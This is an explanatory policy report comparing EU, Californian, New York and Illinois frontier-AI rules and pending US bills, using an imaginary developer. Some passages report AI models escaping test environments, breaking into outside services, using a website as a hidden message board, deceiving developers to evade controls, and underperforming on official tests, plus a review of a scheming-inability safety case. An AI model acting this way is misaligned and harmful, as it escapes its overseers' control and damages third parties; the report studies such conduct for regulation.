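Under the Code, Larkfield should spread responsibility for risk across the company. The AI Office will presume that the following arrangement is sufficient. A board committee oversees the whole process, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. Internal auditors report to the board on whether the system works. Banks organise risk management in a similar way, and the purpose is to ensure that a senior person with no product deadline to meet can object to a release. The board must also ensure that these people have enough staff, money and computing power.

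Employees may notice problems that never reach the board. The Code's signatories promise not to punish staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind employees each year of the company's whistleblower policy. Since August 2026, workers whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection against retaliation.

California has the most detailed whistleblower protection of the three states. Staff responsible for assessing or managing risk can go to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Larkfield must also give them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer with no responsibility for risk has narrower protection. Kodama and Chen explain that general Californian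 labour law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, but a report of a danger that breaks no rule might not be protected.

RAISE has no whistleblower section. Illinois will require large developers to maintain an anonymous reporting process, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

### Monitoring and incidents

Once the model is released, the Code requires Larkfield to keep watching for signs that its risk assessment was wrong. The company might collect user complaints, pay people to find flaws, or search public forums for misuse. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. Larkfield can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication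 of their findings by more than 30 business days. If the model is still among Larkfield's most capable and has changed, an updated report is due within six months.

Each law sets its own deadline for reporting incidents. In Europe, Larkfield has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. California allows 15 days from discovery of the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the company reasonably believes an incident has happened. Both states shorten the deadline to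 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. Suppose Larkfield discovers on 1 October that an agent running on its model has broken into a supplier's servers and copied customer records, without hurting anyone. If this counts as a serious breach, Larkfield should report it to the AI Office by 6 October.

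Larkfield may not have to report the theft to California. According to Kodama and Chen, SB 53's reportable incidents are deaths or injuries from loss of control, deaths or injuries following unauthorised access to the weights, catastrophic risks that materialise, and models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. A data theft that injures nobody and costs $5 million fits only the last category, and only if the agent used deception to get round Larkfield's own safeguards. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours doesn't help with an incident that isn't reportable.

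From 2028, Illinois will require Larkfield to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance, which no other state does, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards. An audit could therefore find that Larkfield ran every test it promised, even if the tests were too easy.

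### Penalties

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, 3% is $60 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than five hours of the company's revenue. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines for several violations could add up, but the European limit is much higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall.

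California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment to "conduct appropriate testing" is much harder to breach than a commitment to test for 20 days.

| | EU Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
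| Due at release | Detailed report to the AI Office | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Reporting required |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Not required | Not required | Annual audit |
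| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, especially risk staff | No section in the law | Anonymous reporting process |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### No law sets a required level of safety

None of the four laws specifies how safe a model has to be. They don't, for example, prohibit a model from doubling an amateur's chance of growing a virus, or require its safeguards to stop 99.9% of attempts to misuse it. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, under which a company has to disclose its risks but the state doesn't decide whether its shares are a good buy. The comparison is useful but limited, because investors can avoid a risky share, whereas people can't opt out of an epidemic that a chatbot helped someone start.

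New York came closest to an outright ban. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", leaving courts to decide what was unreasonable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the governor's amendments removed this prohibition and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

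California's SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. The state's later law, SB 53, dropped both requirements, but New York now has the 72-hour deadline and Illinois requires the audits. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three state laws as apparently coordinated on purpose. For a company like Larkfield, which operates in all three states, the strictest version of each duty is likely to matter most.

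The EU comes closest to a limit on risk today, because the Code's signatories promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. They define "acceptable" themselves, but the Commission can disagree and order them to act. If the Commission has the staff and evidence to make these decisions, its rulings in individual cases could together amount to a safety standard that is not in the legislation.

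### The first months of EU enforcement

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, restrict market access and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is a small team to check several companies whose models change every few months.

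The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most powerful models received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Not every developer received these questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. A company that ignores a request receives another, and then risks a fine.

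The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Many had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none. Publishing a summary is far easier than assessing the risk of a biological attack, so this is a discouraging sign about compliance in general.

Incident reporting was the first safety duty to be publicly tested. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. But in September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed no formal report on an earlier incident, which independent researchers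 had made public. The researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

OpenAI also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The Act isn't clear about how serious an incident must be, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI broke the rules. The Code sets exact reporting deadlines, but they don't help if a company can decide for itself that an incident isn't serious enough to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future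 incidents may not be.

The Commission's public tone hardened in the autumn. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing the broadcaster Euronews. The two companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Both companies have signed the Code, which evidently hadn't given the regulator everything it needed.

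Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about this. If the Act doesn't cover them, a company could have full European duties for the model its customers use but none for the more powerful one in its laboratory. By early December, the Commission's reported enforcement of the safety rules was limited to requests for information and warnings.

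Compliance in California is harder for outsiders to follow. Anyone can read the companies' published frameworks and transparency reports and compare them with what they do in public. But the quarterly summaries on internal use and the incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. Under SB 53, the office won't start publishing anonymised annual reports on incidents until 2027.

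## Should a rule prescribe disclosure, procedure or a limit on risk?

California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose their safety practices, and the EU's Code of Practice adds procedures such as independent testing. A government could also limit the risk itself, which none of the four laws does. Suppose a legislature wants to deal with a single danger, a model that helps criminals break into company networks. It could write any of these rules:

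- Disclosure: publish how you test for this ability and what you do about the results.
- Procedure: run the model on a standard simulated company network. If it completes more than half of the attack, block hacking requests from everyone except vetted security staff.
- Risk limit: show that the chance of your model causing a cyberattack with over $1 billion in damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year.

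### What each rule needs, and how companies could get round it

A disclosure rule is the easiest to enforce, because officials only have to check that a company has published its policy and follows it. It also needs less revision, since it names no test or safeguard that could go out of date. But a company can satisfy it with weak promises, and outsiders may struggle to compare different companies' promises.

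*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three leading developers. OpenAI based its thresholds on what a model can do, Google DeepMind based its thresholds on how much harm a model would add, and the February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework had none. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's safeguards. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, California has to decide how detailed these frameworks should be as it puts SB 53 into practice.

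A procedural rule requires the regulator to know which tests and safeguards work, and to rewrite the rule when they stop working. Compliance is easy to check, but companies can still game the test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. An AI developer could similarly train a model to fail the hacking tasks in the official test while leaving its other hacking skills intact. Some models might recognise the test without anyone training them to.

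Of the three kinds of rule, a limit on risk stays relevant longest, because $1 billion in damage is equally bad whatever technology causes it. It also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards. But someone has to estimate the risk, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to estimate low. The regulator may need to make its own estimate to catch low ones.

| | Disclosure | Procedure | Risk limit |
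|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator needs | Staff to read policies and check that companies follow them | Expertise to choose tests and safeguards, and time to update them | Expertise to check a company's estimate or make its own |
| How a company could game it | Promise little, in vague terms | Pass the test without making the model safer | Choose assumptions that give a low estimate |
| How well it survives technical change | Well, but it doesn't limit the danger | Badly, unless someone keeps updating it | Well, if anyone can estimate the risk |

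### Broad principles first, specific rules later

A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a specific rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Under the principle, the driver decides what is reasonable, and the authorities judge that decision case by case.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely watch how companies apply them, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. As good practice becomes clearer and regulators gain expertise, more requirements would become specific rules. A few requirements could be specific from the start, such as a list of the information developers must report about each model.

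The main argument is that in 2024 nobody knew which practices would keep the risk acceptable. Developers employed many of the leading safety researchers and had full access to their own models, so they were in the best position to find out. A detailed rule might have locked in a poor method and removed the incentive to look for a better one. The proposal also assumes that regulators find it easier to judge a company's safety measures than to design them, and that rich developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more detailed rulebook might be better if these assumptions are wrong. US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles.

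One objection to broad principles is that a company that profits from releasing a model decides what "acceptable" means, and the regulator has to show that it decided wrongly. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles can leave gaps in accountability and are harder to verify, and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. They aren't sure that this favours specific rules, because a company with bad incentives can exploit loopholes in those too, and they propose close oversight to address the problem.

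That answer works only if there are enough overseers. The EU began enforcing its four broad duties with an evaluation unit of 36 people. A government that adopts principles before it hires enough inspectors lets developers judge their own compliance without an outside check. It might do better with a few crude rules, such as a minimum of 20 working days for outside testing. Some subjects are also ready for specific rules, such as the security of model weights, which the Code of Practice covers in detail.

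### How much risk is acceptable?

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, usually without saying what it is. Setting the limit before seeing the results makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever it found is acceptable. A limit expressed in deaths or dollars also makes it possible to compare dangers as different as hacking and biological weapons.

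Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years on average. A danger that kills exactly one person every ten years has the same average, but many regulators set separate limits for events that kill many people at once.

Risk limits in other industries differ widely, so there is no single figure to copy. According to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is unacceptable under a UK limit for transporting dangerous substances, and 1 in a million is acceptable. Under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, even 1 in a billion is unacceptable, which is 100,000 times stricter than the UK figure of 1 in 10,000.

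For nuclear power, the UK regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. These thresholds apply to the risk to one person, so they aren't directly comparable with a limit on the risk of a disaster that kills 1,000.

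In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight. At that rate, 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have one failure about every 33 years.

As the aviation example shows, a limit means little until the regulator says what it applies to. If the limit of 1 in 10,000 applied to each AI model, 30 models could together add three expected deaths a year and a 0.3% yearly chance of a disaster. US regulators faced the same issue with rocket launches. They once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), but later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

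A regulator also has to choose a baseline for measuring risk, since criminals would attack networks even without AI. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit the harm that AI adds. But if each company includes its rivals' models in the baseline, each can argue that its own model adds little harm.

According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction had set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI by April 2026. It argues that the public should debate these rates and governments shouldn't leave them to companies. Companies haven't set these rates either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity.

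### Why nobody knows the probabilities well

Nobody can check a yearly risk figure like 1 in 10,000 by waiting to see what happens. Even if the chance of a disaster were one in four each year, ten years would pass without one about 6% of the time. We would need about 30,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000.

Nuclear engineers get round this by breaking an accident into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve, and combining their probabilities, as a US study of reactor safety did on a large scale in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why this method works poorly for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose model can fail, or help someone do harm, in ways that nobody has listed.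 The EU's Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling, yet Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. Knowledge is also divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the criminals and terrorists who might use them.

The most detailed attempt so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, ransomware against smaller firms, nine security experts estimated how much AI would change the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and one gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI. The team then had language models play the experts. The language models' estimates of probabilities were close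 to the experts', but their estimates of quantities were much lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Based on the nine models, the AI of late 2025 appeared to raise the risk in seven of the nine cases. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when risk is described with words like "significant".

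Even the harm that exists without AI is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model added 1%, the extra damage could be from $1 billion to $10 billion a year, even if the 1% were known exactly.

People disagree far more about the risk of losing control over AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) borrows an example from the AI Futures Project in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a cap. These figures are judgements about a scenario, not measurements, but anyone who finds them plausible would think a limit of 1 in 10,000 far out of reach.

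### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of harm are too uncertain to be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They propose using these estimates to help choose capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Tests of ability are more reliable than estimates of harm, so the capability threshold would guide the decision on each model.

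Anterola and colleagues show how to connect the two, by calculating the expected damage for each kind of attack:

expected yearly damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 2,000 attempts a year on mid-sized firms without AI, 5% succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If a public model with a certain test score would raise the attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 8%, the damage would be $240 million, so the model would add $140 million. If the limit on added damage is $50 million, the company could not release a model with that score to the public without more safeguards. It could release the model to vetted customers only, if that would cut the added damage by 70%, to $42 million.

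When a risk estimate multiplies the probabilities of several steps, small disagreements about each step can change the estimate a lot. If an attack has four steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. At 60% a step, it succeeds about 13% of the time, which roughly doubles the expected damage.

This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform the thresholds without determining them. A company could keep a threshold that appears too high if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate, or if the ability had large benefits. That is reasonable when the estimates are poor, but it also lets a company ignore an unwelcome result. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring a company that crosses a risk limit to notify the regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

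### Safety cases

In many industries, a company shows that it has met a principle or a risk limit by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the company gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. Safety cases spread after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules didn't make companies think through the safety of the whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends them for the highest-risk AI models.

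Larkfield, the imaginary developer, might write this one:

- Claim: over the next year, selling access to our model will add less than $50 million in expected damage from cyberattacks.
- Argument: our filter blocks nearly all harmful requests, and the model is too weak at the hardest steps to help much with those that get through.
- Evidence: with safeguards off, the model failed the later stages of every simulated attack. Outside testers sent the filter 1,000 harmful requests, and one got through.

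Under a safety framework, Larkfield might only have to show that the model scored below a threshold. In a safety case, it also has to explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough. A reader can then question a particular step in the explanation, such as whether the simulated networks resemble real ones.

An argument that depends on many claims is less certain than any one of them. If a company's case depends on ten independent claims and the company is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole case, it would have to be about 99.5% sure of each claim. The claims may not be independent, because one mistake about how the model behaves under test could undermine several at once.

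### Reopening a case when an assumption fails

Larkfield's case could become wrong without any change to the model, for example if criminals found a new way past the filter. In a sample case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts, and for extra training that uses 10% as much computing as the original training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the company has to write a new case.

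A "dynamic" safety case also links its claims to measurements that continue after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this a living safety case and recommends alert levels for the measurements and dated evidence for each version of the system. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes earlier work in which engineers start with a probability, update it with counts from real use, and recalculate the overall risk.

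Larkfield could do this with its filter, which missed one of 1,000 test requests. After release, staff check 2,000 real harmful requests and find that the filter missed nine. The combined rate is 10 misses in 3,000, or one in 300, which is more than three times the rate in the safety case. Larkfield would have to reopen the case and either improve the filter or show that the claim still holds.

The method suits failures that people can count. It is much less useful for checking an assumption such as "the model didn't hide its abilities during testing", because a model that hides them well leaves no visible failures to count. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes similar monitoring for autonomous systems. Designers of those systems can often state in advance the conditions in which they should work, which is much harder to do for a chatbot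 with millions of users.

### What happened when outsiders reviewed a real safety case

Buhl and colleagues found little evidence on whether safety cases make any industry safer, although most practitioners think they do. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are hard to write and review. The first detailed outside reviews for frontier AI suggest that both views are partly right.

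*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company argued that to do this a model would need both an understanding of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that Gemini lacked at least one.

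The reviewers found that the case didn't define "severe harm" or say how long it would remain valid. They also challenged the premise that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had acted stealthily. The test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

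Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one. They praised its unusual clarity, which made the weak points easier to find. A regulator with only a list of test scores might have missed those weak points.

The review took six people about four person-months in total and covered one danger, with one round of comments. At that pace, reviewing 30 models for the four dangers in the EU's Code would take 40 person-years, more than the EU's evaluation unit could provide in a year. Practised reviewers would probably be faster, and Barrett and colleagues had to do some analysis that a developer could have supplied. But a real review would also need time for the developer to reply and for the reviewers to check its changes.

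Reviewers are scarce, so it makes sense to save safety cases for dangers that simpler rules handle badly. For cyberattacks, simulated networks and some data on past damage already exist, so a regulator could require a common test now and use rough damage estimates to choose the threshold. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a numerical limit. A government could instead set a cautious capability threshold and require a safety case from any company whose model crosses it.

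## What stricter requirements has the US Congress been offered?

The three texts in Congress (FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI) would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the federal government the power to block dangerous models. They differ in who would test the models and what requirements a model would have to meet. Anthropic has circulated a fourth text, which would allow blocking under much narrower conditions.

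The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft in June 2026, then called the Great American AI Act. The formal bill, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (July 2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. By 4 December Trahan had a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had not joined it, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two were still talking.

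Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. A day earlier, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, also announced on Targeted News Service. SAFE AI is the only one of the three proposals with backing from both parties, because Maloy is a Republican.

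### Who would test the models?

FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the July version of the bill, in which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee these organisations, write the rules and receive incident reports. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to produce three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks.

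SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Schiff (2026) had argued for something similar in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and wanted the law to require them.

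Private assessors would spare the government from hiring large numbers of specialists, but most of that industry does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint that also relied on private assessors, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories. It thinks government testing could be faster and more independent at that scale.

### What would a model have to satisfy?

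FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version's minimum requirements applied to the safety framework, not the model. Such a rule could make Larkfield, the imaginary developer, state how much help with growing a virus it considers too much, but Larkfield would still choose the limit.

The SAFE AI draft would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, so officials could hold every developer to the same standards. The Commerce Secretary could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models (called CAISI until 2026), could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities.

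MONITOR would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, so a model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it. A regulator that only had the power to block releases would have to act to stop one. This difference matters most when an agency is short of staff or unsure what a test result means.

Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI the strongest of the three. That is fair when comparing the content of the rules, since a licence is only as strict as the grounds for refusing it. But MONITOR puts more pressure on a company to produce evidence, because the company can't release anything until the regulator is satisfied.

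SAFE AI's main weakness is the 18-month wait before most of its measures start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the delayed measures would begin on 1 September 2028. By then, at the rate Epoch AI projects, the largest training run would use about ten times as much computing as on the day of the vote.

### Models inside the company, and liability for harm

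OpenAI was testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a check only before release comes too late to prevent an accident like that. SAFE AI addresses this by requiring tests before internal use. MONITOR's licence is for release, so it doesn't by itself prevent a company from running an unapproved model on its own computers for months.

FRONTIER's July version would at least have required developers to report such accidents to the government. Its definition of a critical safety incident included unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. If an agent running on Larkfield's model broke into a supplier's servers, Larkfield might have had to report it under the July bill, even if California's law didn't require it to.

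SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The supplier could then sue Larkfield for its losses, even though nobody at Larkfield intended the break-in. Larkfield's liability is less clear if the model attacked the supplier because a criminal asked it to. Courts would have to decide whose intention counts, since the criminal intended the attack but Larkfield did not.

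The June draft that preceded FRONTIER set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A developer would pay the government the same amount whether the violation led to $10,000 in damage or $10 billion. SAFE AI would have civil penalties too, but it would also make developers liable to victims, and that liability would grow with the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harms the part of such a regime that gives the other duties consequences, and also the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

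### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Under that wording, the government couldn't block a model for teaching people to make nerve gas, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes chemical weapons.

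The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company has to assess and plan for. Anthropic's draft instead uses them as a threshold that the government has to meet before it can act, and adds the word "imminent".

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency or official could suspend one. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

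Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check companies and their models periodically. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Companies would also have to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, much as the states already require.

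An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft, saying that it put into legal form proposals the company had made publicly since June and calling them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) and Bot Mutiny report. The company also had recent reasons to want limits on official discretion. Over the summer, sweeping export controls had shut down two of its most advanced models after a rapid series of calls between officials and executives. A high legal bar and an independent judge would make another such shutdown much harder.

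The draft still angered many people who usually agree with Anthropic. Hashim argues that the draft might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on the market. That instruction would favour the company in a close case, although a judge would presumably consider both harms, since the government would first have to prove an imminent disaster.

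Critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress. Since the draft would also override some state laws, a mistake in it could last for years.

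Hashim does credit the draft with some improvements on FRONTIER, including on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 20 October Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough". He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

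### A dangerous model with no attack in sight

Suppose Larkfield wants to release a new model next month. Testers find that, with the safeguards off, it can complete nearly all of a simulated attack on a regional power grid. With the safeguards on, they get past the filter in an afternoon. They estimate a 2% chance that somebody will use the model to cause more than $1 billion in damage within a year of release. That is 200 times a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, but no police force or intelligence agency knows of anyone planning such an attack.

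Under MONITOR, the regulator could refuse the licence without finding a plot. Larkfield would then have to fix the filter or make a better case.

Once SAFE AI's main provisions were in force, Larkfield would have to meet the government's standard, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release if the risk seemed unacceptable. During the first 18 months, the Secretary would have only the emergency power. Rep. Sara Jacobs described this in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Larkfield's lawyers would argue that the danger is not immediate if nobody is planning an attack, and the government could reply that it becomes immediate on the day of release.

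FRONTIER would probably let the government stop the model too, since it includes a power to block dangerous models. But without a federal standard, officials would have to explain why this model's risk is too high when no rule sets a limit. Larkfield could point to a rival's model with similar scores that is already on sale.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government probably could not stop Larkfield's release. The damage is large enough and cyberattacks are on the draft's list, but a 2% chance spread over a year is hard to call imminent. The Commerce Department could argue that release itself makes the risk imminent, but it would have to convince a judge who owed its experts no deference and had to consider Larkfield's losses.

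| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revised version public by 4 December 2026 | Announced for introduction 3 December 2026 | Discussion draft published 2 December 2026 | Leaked 16 October 2026, with a partial rewrite promised |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department |
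| What the model must satisfy | No binding federal standard | Approval before release | Binding federal standards | No federal standard |
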